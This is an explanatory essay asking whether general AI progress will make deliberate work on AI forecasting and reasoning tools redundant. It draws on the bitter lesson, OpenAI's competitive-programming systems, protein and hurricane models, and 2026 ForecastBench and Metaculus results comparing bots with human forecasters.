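# Will general AI progress supply good reasoning tools before the critical period of AI development?

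## What does it mean to say that good reasoning tools will come anyway?

Reasoning tools are AI systems that help people find out what is true, what is likely to happen and what to do. The literature also calls them "epistemic tools", where "epistemic" means "relating to knowledge", and calls the work of building them "AI for epistemics". Over the past few years, a small group of researchers has argued that somebody should build these tools deliberately and soon, so that governments, AI companies and the public have them before the most dangerous period of AI development.

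The redundancy objection is that work on reasoning tools adds little, because general AI progress will deliver the tools anyway. AI companies already spend billions on making their models better at nearly everything, and that ought to include weighing evidence. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who wrote *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, would like perhaps a few hundred more people to enter the field. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), written by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, goes much further. It proposes that around 30% of the people who work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) concentrate on helpful AI applications now, with reasoning tools as one main group. If the objection holds, most of those people should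 work on something else.

### What the tools are for

Forecasting is the easiest function to picture. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, asked competing AI programs whether OpenAI would file the first papers for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Each program gave a probability, and once the date arrived, anyone could see which had been close.

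Research synthesis means reading what others have found and drawing an overall conclusion. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does this by hand. To decide whether free bed nets save lives cheaply enough to recommend, its staff collect the trials, judge which to believe, and publish their reasoning so that critics can check it. In *Project ideas*, the AI strategy researcher Lukas Finnveden proposed an organisation that would use frontier AI to do research in GiveWell's style on a much wider set of topics.

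Strategic advice covers questions such as what would happen if the United States made a particular deal with China over advanced AI, an example from Finnveden's later essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024). An adviser has to guess how each side might cheat and what monitoring could catch, and decide what to do if the talks collapse. There is never a known correct answer to check the advice against, and people may still disagree years later about whether it was good.

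Finnveden groups forecasting, policy development and geopolitical strategy as "understanding" and contrasts them with "building", which includes coding, robotics and AI research itself. Building usually gives better feedback and is easier to model with precise mathematics. Its problems can be split into separate parts, and fewer people have a political stake in the answers. Finnveden allows exceptions to each of these differences, but they are a first reason to doubt that progress in building carries over fully to understanding.

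### Models, scaffolds and crunch time

A general model is a frontier AI model that a company trains for all purposes, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model first learns from an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant and improves it at particular kinds of task. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements. Companies therefore have some choice over what a model gets good at.

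A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it steps, search, tools and several attempts. The bots in Metaculus's tournament range from those with very simple scaffolds to those with elaborate ones. Metaculus's own baseline bots give the model a news summary and one short prompt. The prompt tells the model to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve No or Yes, and then to give a probability. GreeneiBot2, which beat 172 other bots, does far more. Its maker says it runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, checks its forecasts against the platform's rules and pools the results of several runs. Both kinds of bot rely on general models that anyone can rent. A good score for GreeneiBot2 is due partly to the models and partly to the scaffold, and much of the dispute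 about redundancy is over how much each contributes.

Crunch time is the period in which AI does much of AI research, capabilities rise fast, and people make the most consequential decisions about AI. Its start and end are not clearly defined. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra, another AI strategy researcher, described a window that might last only 12 months.

### Where the objection comes from

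Some of the most careful statements of the objection come from people who want the tools. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden named the prospect that AI can help solve certain hard questions later as one of the best arguments against working on them today. Finnveden's reply was that nobody knows whether AI will be able to analyse such problems before it can cause them. The 2024 essay instead uses the objection to choose between projects. Finnveden thinks it is easy to make AI reason better in the short run, but expects a lot of that work to stop mattering after a couple of years. Finnveden therefore prefers projects that more computing power would not make pointless and that industry is not already pursuing hard.

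Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the market to produce valuable applications not long after they become possible, and find it hard to imagine anyone speeding up a key one by decades. They think a dedicated effort might bring the most obviously profitable applications forward by a few weeks or months. Where the incentive is weak or the product is hard to envision, they think the gain could be many months or even years.

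Qureshi's profile discusses the objection as a career question, asking why someone shouldn't leave the tools to companies, which would build them for money, and do something else. Qureshi grants this "to some extent" but gives several replies. A dedicated project can make a tool available sooner. If a rival overtakes it, the project may still have attracted investment or built up knowledge that speeds the next tool. Companies have little commercial incentive to build some tools, such as those for forecasting for purposes other than trading. And people who wait may get good tools only after AI has matched humans in every area, when it could be too late to use them.

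Qureshi also points to the lag between when a product becomes possible and when it exists, citing mRNA vaccines. The underlying technology worked by the mid-2000s, but no COVID-19 vaccine arrived until late 2020. This example is weak because nobody could have designed the vaccine before the virus appeared, and it then took less than a year. A defender of the redundancy objection could cite the same history as evidence that products follow demand. Qureshi's point still holds to the extent that most of a year was a long time to wait in a pandemic.

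The best support for the objection comes from Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026). They argue that once AI can do much of research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. The scarce inputs will then be computing power, users' trust, and ground truth (known correct answers for training or grading a system). But they are also fairly confident that today's models could already support a number of very useful tools that nobody has built. This is informed opinion and hasn't been tested, but if it is right, general AI progress alone is already producing tools later than they could be built.

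### The argument step by step

Stated in full, the objection is a chain of four premises and a conclusion.

1. General AI progress produces the skill of reasoning well about evidence, the future and what to do.
2. The skill appears in products that people use.
3. Those products cover the functions that matter.
4. All this happens before crunch time.

Therefore, deliberate effort on reasoning tools adds little.

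The conclusion follows only if the tools are adequate and come by default. A tool is adequate if it is accurate on the relevant questions, people trust it for good reason, and decision-makers use it. A tool can meet some of these conditions but not others, as when decision-makers don't use an accurate tool. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) observes that language models already curate the information people receive, often in place of a search engine, and frequently supply specialised advice. This heavy use doesn't show that the models are adequate, because they may be unreliable.

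"By default" means without effort aimed at public or safety benefit. A forecasting product that a company builds for hedge funds comes by default, but the same product built by a team on a charity's payroll does not. Nor does the work of an employee at an AI company who pushes for better forecasting out of worry about AI risk. The default is hard to observe on this definition, because such efforts contributed to some of the progress that one might credit to the market. For example, Forethought's 2024 essay notes that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy paid the company FutureSearch to develop tests of AI forecasting, which every developer can use as targets.

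Different evidence would count against each premise. The first would be doubtful if new models improved greatly at code and mathematics while their forecasts, reviews and advice barely improved, or if specialised systems stayed ahead of general models for several generations. The second fails if researchers can get good judgement from a model under the best known conditions but ordinary users of the same model can't. This difference is called the elicitation gap. To test the third, one has to look for tools that the market doesn't supply. For instance, companies might sell excellent forecasts of share prices but none of treaty violations. The fourth is about timing, and would be false if AI were doing much of AI research while the tools were still weak, or while ministries still had no way to buy and check them.

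The four premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, should give all four together 0.8⁴, or about 41%. (The 80% is only for illustration, and the premises may deserve very different numbers.) But even if a premise is false, deliberate work is worth doing only where it can fix the problem that makes it false. If ministers ignore good advice whatever its source, for example, then adequate tools will not come by default, but a charity's tool will go unused just as a company's would.

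### Never needed, or needed for a few months?

"Adds little" is ambiguous. It might mean that nobody ever needed the special tool, because general models were as good by the time anyone had a use for it. Or it might mean that the tool helps for some months until the next models overtake it. Being overtaken doesn't prove that the tool was never needed, though people sometimes treat it as proof. The quantity to estimate is counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier a tool exists, or people use it, because someone worked on it deliberately.

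*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasting by roughly as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. The scaffold is obsolete once models catch up, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that a short-lived gain can still be worth the effort if it falls in a critical period or leaves something useful behind, such as better training data.

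However, the nine-month estimate assumes that progress continues at roughly its recent pace. If ten years of progress happened in one year during the critical period, the same lead would last about four weeks. The special tool would be just as far ahead during those weeks, but its value would depend on whether an important decision fell within them, or on whether its builders could refit the scaffold to each new model as it came out.

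### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting has a settled way of keeping score, and a good part of the evidence on the first premise takes that form. The commonest measure is the Brier score. For each question, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast probability, square the result, and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

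Lower is better. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, 0 is perfect accuracy, 1 is perfect inaccuracy, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Take a forecaster with four questions:

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 10% | No | 0.01 |
| 70% | No | 0.49 |

The squares add up to 0.63, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of about 0.16. One badly wrong forecast accounts for more than three-quarters of the total. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so it is only safe to compare systems that answered the same questions.

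Metaculus builds that comparison into its scoring. It starts from the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everybody else's on the same question, so higher is better. The peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a bot can do well just because the other forecasters are weak.

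The Brier score and the log score are both "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. The log score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

To set a team of bots against a team of professional forecasters, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, an analysis of its tournament in the third quarter of 2024, gives the formula for a question that resolves Yes:

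Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(p/q)

Here p is the bots' median probability of Yes and q is the professionals'. If the answer is No, the formula uses their probabilities of No instead. Suppose the bots say 60% and the professionals say 75%. If the answer is Yes, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or −22.3. If it is No, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25), or +47.0. The worse forecaster can therefore win a single question by a wide margin. If 75% was the right probability, the bots would lose about 5 points per question on average, but it would take many questions for that to show.

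In spring 2026 the bots averaged −1.25 over 99 questions. This means that they gave what happened a probability roughly 1% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did (for example, 49.4% instead of 50%). The 95% confidence interval, −4.87 to 2.37, was too wide to tell which team was better.

A literature review or strategic advice has no such formula, so graders mostly have to rely on human judgement. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt point out in the April 2026 article that, in conceptual work, people are poor at telling in the moment whether an explanation has clarified something or just feels satisfying.

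## Do general methods with more computing always overtake specialised tools?

People who expect general AI progress to supply reasoning tools often appeal to the "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, coined the name. If the lesson holds for judgement as well as for games, a later general model will outperform any forecasting tool a small team builds this year, without drawing on the team's work.

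### What Sutton argued

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew the claim from 70 years of AI research, particularly four episodes. In 1997 a chess machine beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching huge numbers of possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game, and they took the result badly. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.

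In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation, and won. Deep learning later relied even less on built-in knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, early programs searched for edges or cylinder-like shapes that researchers had specified. Modern neural networks learn which features to detect and keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

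Sutton's explanation is that computing gets cheaper roughly exponentially, while researchers plan as if the amount they have will stay fixed. If it did, adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing becomes available. Search and learning can use it, but a system full of hand-written rules mostly can't, and the rules may make it harder to switch to a method that can. Researchers also grow attached to the approach they have spent years on.

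Sutton's essay makes a more limited claim than some of the arguments that cite it. He gives no timetable, and he writes that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term". He recommends general methods, not one general model for everything, and he doesn't warn against choosing a domain. All the winning systems in his examples were specialised. The chess machine ran on special hardware and couldn't play Go, and the speech recognisers couldn't label a photograph.

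The economist Brad DeLong (2025), who reprinted Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods plus computing keep winning, but asks for what range of problems. In Sutton's four cases, it was fairly easy to tell success from failure. For example, a game has a winner, and a transcript can be checked against what the speaker said. None of the cases comes from a field like diplomacy, where success is harder to judge.

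### A contest strategy that lasted a few months

The usual example among language models is BloombergGPT, which the financial-data company Bloomberg trained on a mixture of financial documents and ordinary text and announced in 2023. GPT-4, a general model from the same year, soon beat it on several public tests of financial language. People probably read too much into this result, because GPT-4 was almost certainly a much larger and more expensive model, and its advantage may have come only from more computing.

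An OpenAI paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), allows a much closer comparison. It concerns three systems from the same company. The first, o1, was a general reasoning model. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI turned o1 into a specialised system called o1-ioi. Engineers trained it further on programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit:

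1. They split each contest problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. The model also wrote test inputs. Programs that gave the same outputs on all of them went into the same cluster.
3. A scoring formula ranked the clusters, with penalties that the engineers had tuned on earlier years' contests.
4. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

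The third system, o3, was a later general model with more reinforcement learning and none of this procedure. OpenAI compared all three on simulated contests from the website CodeForces, which gives competitors a rating:

| System | Rating | Percentile of human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
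| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialising raised the rating by 541 points. About three-quarters of that gain came from the procedure for choosing answers, and one simple rule in it, discarding programs that failed the public tests, accounted for more than half of the 541 points. The next general model was rated another 510 points higher without using the procedure.

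The results at the contest itself were similar. Competing live, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 randomly chosen candidates per problem would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the submission limit from 50 per problem to 10,000, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The model had therefore written gold-medal answers, but the engineers' procedure didn't select enough of them in 50 submissions. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with the 50-submission limit. The model wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation, and scored 396. In training, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and compare its output with that of a faster one, which did part of what the engineers' clustering step had done.

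This is good evidence for the redundancy objection. The paper came out only about five months after the contest. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, using a version with more recent training data, but that version's training cut-off was still before the contest, and a search found no sign that the problems had leaked. Still, anyone who needed the best possible score in September 2024 needed the hand-built procedure, which added nearly 60 points in the contest.

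Developers also keep using similar procedures. A year later, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) described work at the chip company NVIDIA with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. The system generated many programs, clustered them by behaviour, ranked the clusters and submitted answers in rotation, much as OpenAI had done with o1-ioi. It reached gold-medal level on the 2025 contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes another specialised system, which combines extra training on contest problems with a procedure for correcting answers in several rounds. A scaffold that is useless to the company with the strongest model can still help people who have to work with a weaker one. These might include a government that won't send confidential questions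 to a commercial model.

### Proteins and hurricanes

Two scientific cases from 2026 are less clear-cut. In November, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models can design proteins using only reasoning and code. Until recently, this was work for specialised biology models. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model that generates protein shapes, reported 19%, though from a different experiment.

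An unreleased OpenAI model may already have gone further. 凤凰网 reported that 43.7% of its designs met the requirements on MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody had yet checked the MotifBench result in a laboratory, and RFdiffusion3, a newer specialised model, is now available.

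Anthropic instead had its general model, Claude, run RFdiffusion3 and other specialised models. According to *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026), Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with hit rates of about 22% to 35%. Its prompt contained about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of guidance on running a protein-design project, including which tools to use and what could go wrong. In August 2026, the specialised models and this human knowledge were evidently still useful, though Sutton expected that kind of knowledge to stop being so.

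Some biologists are applying Sutton's lesson in their field. The research organisation Biohub scaled up its protein model ESMFold2 much as AI companies scale language models, and the podcast Latent.Space described this as an example of the lesson. According to the podcast, ESMFold2 can beat more specialised systems at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. That is a general method overtaking narrower ones, but the model still only does biology.

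The source of the general models' new skill is also disputed. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that the models predict protein structures largely from memory, after training on a great deal of biological data. If so, general models are catching up partly because specialists spent decades collecting that data.

Hurricane forecasting is the best recent case for specialised tools. Google DeepMind built an AI model for weather and cyclones whose forecasts can give an extra day of warning, according to the company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to 6 September, the model's five-day predictions of storms' paths were up to 30% more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In October, it correctly predicted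 that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models pointed to Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

The model only matched the official forecasts in predicting how strong storms would be. HCCA, a program that combines the best available models and corrects their biases as it goes, did best. The European weather centre's AI model did worse than a simple historical average would have. In August its developers added a small correction to the model's output, which Lowry says cut the error to a third in tests on 2025's storms. HCCA and this correction are modest pieces of engineering built around existing models, and both helped straight away.

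DeepMind's success fits the bitter lesson, because a system that learned from data beat simulations that scientists built from atmospheric physics. It also counts against the stronger idea that specialised tools are a waste of time, because a team that trained a model for one domain gave forecasters a better tool. But Lowry's comparison didn't include a general model such as GPT-6 or Claude, so it can't show how long the specialised model will stay ahead.

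### From the bitter lesson to redundancy

Anyone who bases the redundancy objection on Sutton's essay has to argue, roughly, that reasoning tools consist of human knowledge added to a general model, and that general methods overtake such knowledge as computing gets cheaper. They also have to argue that this will happen in forecasting, research synthesis and strategic advice, as it did in chess, and that it will happen before anyone badly needs the tools.

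The objection's first step is true of some tools, such as a prompt or a fixed sequence of research steps, which add human knowledge to a model. But a model trained on the outcomes of a million forecasting questions would also be a reasoning tool, and its skill would come from learning, as it does for DeepMind's hurricane model. In defence of the objection, AI companies might train their general models on the same questions, and OpenAI's protein results suggest that one general model can do the job of a specialised one. Somebody would still have to collect the questions and decide that the training is worth the cost.

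The contest results support the second step well, at least for programming. The third step is much weaker. Search and learning need a signal that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. In programming, this signal is easy to get because a computer can run the program and check its output.

In forecasting, the supply of such signals depends on how far ahead the questions look. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects plenty of data for questions about tomorrow's news. For questions one to twelve months out, Finnveden expects enough to learn which styles of reasoning work, but too little to train the finer instincts. Beyond a year there are no outcomes to train on, so developers will have to fall back on human feedback. More computing in 2026 cannot reveal how a question about 2030 turns out. Training for strategic advice is harder still because it has no known correct answers.

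The best reply is that skills carry over. A model that has learned to catch its own mistakes in code may also catch them in an argument about arms control. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* contains some evidence of transfer. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points without any special procedure. However, tests decide whether those answers are right too, so this is transfer between checkable tasks. It doesn't show how much carries over to tasks that nobody can check, which the objection depends on.

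Sutton's "long run" has varied from months to decades. Statistical methods took decades to become dominant in language processing, and computers beat the best human players at Go 20 years after they did so at chess. The o1-ioi procedure was out of date within months. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) cites automated translation as a case where deep learning made earlier tools irrelevant. However, people had already used those tools for years. The same appendices suggest that markets might take a year or two to make up for the lack of a tool that nobody deliberately built. A delay of that length could last for the whole critical period.

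### Which projects would last?

Finnveden favours projects that use computation rather than human knowledge, so that they benefit from cheaper computing, and that avoid what industry will build better anyway. For example, industry already has strong reasons to develop methods for training on synthetic data, and agents that can work for long periods or navigate software made for humans.

A hand-written forecasting prompt fails both tests. Such a prompt might tell the model to start from the base rate (how often similar things have happened) and then adjust for the details of the case. Finnveden expects future systems to use base rates when they help, as good human forecasters do, without needing a fixed step for it. AI companies also have strong reasons to train models to plan their own reasoning. The prompt may still be worth a day's work, but it isn't worth spending three years on.

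Automatic question generation does much better on the first test. Finnveden describes one AI system writing questions about the next day's newspaper, others forecasting the answers, and others reading the paper to record what happened. More computing means more questions to train on. The second test is harder to apply. AI companies and trading firms have obvious reasons to generate questions about share prices and company results, so a charity would probably add more by generating questions about other topics, such as whether governments keep to agreements on AI.

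Some of the work is also dull enough that others may not do it. One way to get more data is to test a model on past events it hasn't seen, but a web article updated after the event can reveal the answer. One research team that Finnveden cites dealt with this by using only a few websites with reliable dates, which meant ignoring most of the web.

A benchmark sets a target for a system without putting human knowledge into it. A good benchmark becomes more useful as models improve, until they reach the top of the scale. The programming olympiad became a benchmark by accident, and researchers were still measuring new systems against it in 2026, after o1-ioi had been superseded. Forecasting benchmarks have an advantage because new events keep providing questions. On the second test, companies will certainly build benchmarks for their own products, but a buyer has good reason to want one from somebody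 who isn't selling a model.

Suppose experienced forecasters and policy analysts grade several thousand pieces of AI advice and explain their grades. A learning method can use these judgements as a signal of success, much as speech recognisers learned from large sets of examples. Nobody has to write the experts' knowledge into the system as rules, which is the approach Sutton warned against. The Forethought appendices likewise favour curating good datasets over improving scaffolds for particular models, because a dataset is more likely to remain useful when the model changes. But if the experts are wrong, a model that learns to get good grades from them will copy their mistakes, and this problem gets worse as the model comes to know more than they do.

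Finnveden suggests studying AI advice through forecasts of the coming months. Researchers would give people AI advice, wait for the outcomes, and see which kinds of argument had made their forecasts more accurate and which had misled them. They could then use what they learned to grade longer-range advice. AI companies might eventually run such studies themselves, but part of the work has to be done before then. Researchers can train a model on old data alone and test it on later events, but people can't forget the news they have already read. Anyone who wants to know in 2028 how AI advice affected people's forecasts in 2026 will therefore need records collected at the time.

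## How well do AI systems forecast by late 2026?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions about the next few weeks or months. They were clearly worse as recently as mid-2025. This is the best evidence for the redundancy objection.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Every two weeks the institute sets 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated figures such as share prices, inflation and counts of riots. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September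 2025.

Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a model can't have memorised them. Forecasters often answer different sets of questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for how hard the questions were.

In October 2025 progress looked slow. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). GPT-4, released nearly two years before GPT-4.5, had scored 0.131. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

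The best systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters four months early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from a company called Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Roughly, each p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. None is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence of equality, and the superforecasters may well still be a little better than the Google DeepMind system.

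The July result also isn't quite comparable to the October projection, because the projection was for models with a basic prompt and no access to news, while the July systems could use search, extra training and several models at once.

The institute gives substantial caveats. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time. Rankings may shift as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

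The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The blogger Scott Alexander talked to people at the institute and still relied on the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (19 November 2026).

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus's bot tournaments, now called FutureEval, don't need this extrapolation, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. The people are ten "Pro Forecasters", whom Metaculus picks for their record on its site. In spring 2026 the contest worked like this:

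1. Metaculus released 327 questions one at a time and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer each. It later threw out 30 of them.
2. About a third of the questions, chosen at random, also went to the professionals. They had three days for each and could discuss it among themselves, but the bots couldn't see their forecasts.
3. The bots' results on the remaining questions decided which ten would form the bot team. A bot therefore couldn't get onto the team by being lucky on the questions that counted.
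4. Metaculus pooled each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and calculated the head-to-head score.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest score on 1 December. The full series is:

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
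| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

At −20, the bots gave what happened a 41% chance where the professionals gave it 50%. At −0.26 the difference almost disappears.

The improvement from −20.03 to −1.25 is much too large to be luck, because the two confidence intervals are far apart. The spring interval was also less than half as wide as the Q2 2025 interval, on a similar number of questions. This suggests that the teams had started giving similar probabilities on individual questions, and that large wins and losses weren't just cancelling out.

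However, the series doesn't show steady progress. Over the first four seasons, the bots did not narrow the gap with the professionals, even though their underlying models improved. The next score is from spring 2026, by which time the gap had closed, so we don't know exactly when it closed. The further change in summer was too small to be meaningful. The summer p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be several points better.

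The professionals also look stronger individually. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Most bots were a good deal worse than the best ones. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 summer bots would have scored −12.08.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots answer about fifty questions over a season. A bot from Mantic, a forecasting start-up, came fourth in the Cup that ended in January 2026, the best result for an AI system up to then. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that a bot from another start-up, Preseen, came third in the spring Cup, behind two people.

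Partway through the summer Cup, Metaculus users estimated a 15% chance that a bot would win. But de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by 20 August a bot called laertes led the interim standings and bots held five of the top ten places. The fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

With only fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the standings. When Astral Codex Ten checked the summer standings in July, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, says the Cup results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. He had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

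### Which leaders are general models?

Most of the systems at the top are purpose-built scaffolds around general models.

| Entry | Result in 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | Top AI system on ForecastBench in July | Purpose-built: writes sub-questions, searches, filters the results and combines several models |
| xAI and Google DeepMind | Indistinguishable from superforecasters in July | Companies that make general models, but the rules allow scaffolds and extra training |
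| GreeneiBot2 | First of 173 bots in spring FutureEval | Purpose-built |
| Preseen | Third in the spring Cup | Purpose-built |
| laertes | First in the summer Cup on 20 August | Purpose-built |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Metaculus's standard prompt | 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup | General model |

The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because many people who enter the Cup answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Claude was still 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of them, which puts it in the bottom half.

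Strictly, then, the evidence of parity is for general models plus engineering. A defender of the objection can reply that the engineering was easy to obtain. Metaculus found that hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament, which had a $50,000 prize pool. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

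### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied to the July announcement within about a week with *Not So Fast*, which objects that the superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions in a single exercise in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. AI developers can enter improved systems every two weeks. One respondent to an earlier survey, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, worried that with enough attempts some system would pass the human score by chance.

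This criticism of ForecastBench seems right, and the institute concedes part of it. It applies much less to FutureEval, where the professionals are current, can talk to each other and get far more time than the bots. *Not So Fast* cited Metaculus as support because the professionals there had beaten the bots by a large margin in every contest. That evidence soon went out of date, when Wilson (2026) published the spring result on 2 September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

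Part of the complaint is still valid. FutureEval scores each forecast at one moment, so it doesn't test how well people or bots revise their views over several weeks. Its questions are also all short-term. Good Judgment would like a contest in which real decision-makers choose questions with a range of time horizons and forecasters keep updating their answers.

### Does anyone beat the market price?

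On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due, so they can do fairly well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly did this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price.

A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much copying is worth. ForecastBench's scoring starts by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on the same questions. For the superforecasters this gives 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173, and a negative number means that they did better than the market. The next step adds the market's average Brier score over all the questions in the pool, which was 0.0769 in August, and converts the result to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50 is what someone gets by always saying 50%:

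Score = 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6

Cassi's system, with a difference of −0.0220, scores 76.6. A forecaster who submits the displayed price scores about 70.9, called the "copier line". Three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored at or below that line.

Dominus also tested 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median, against the market. 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison slightly favors the market, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days more recent than the price the forecasters saw.

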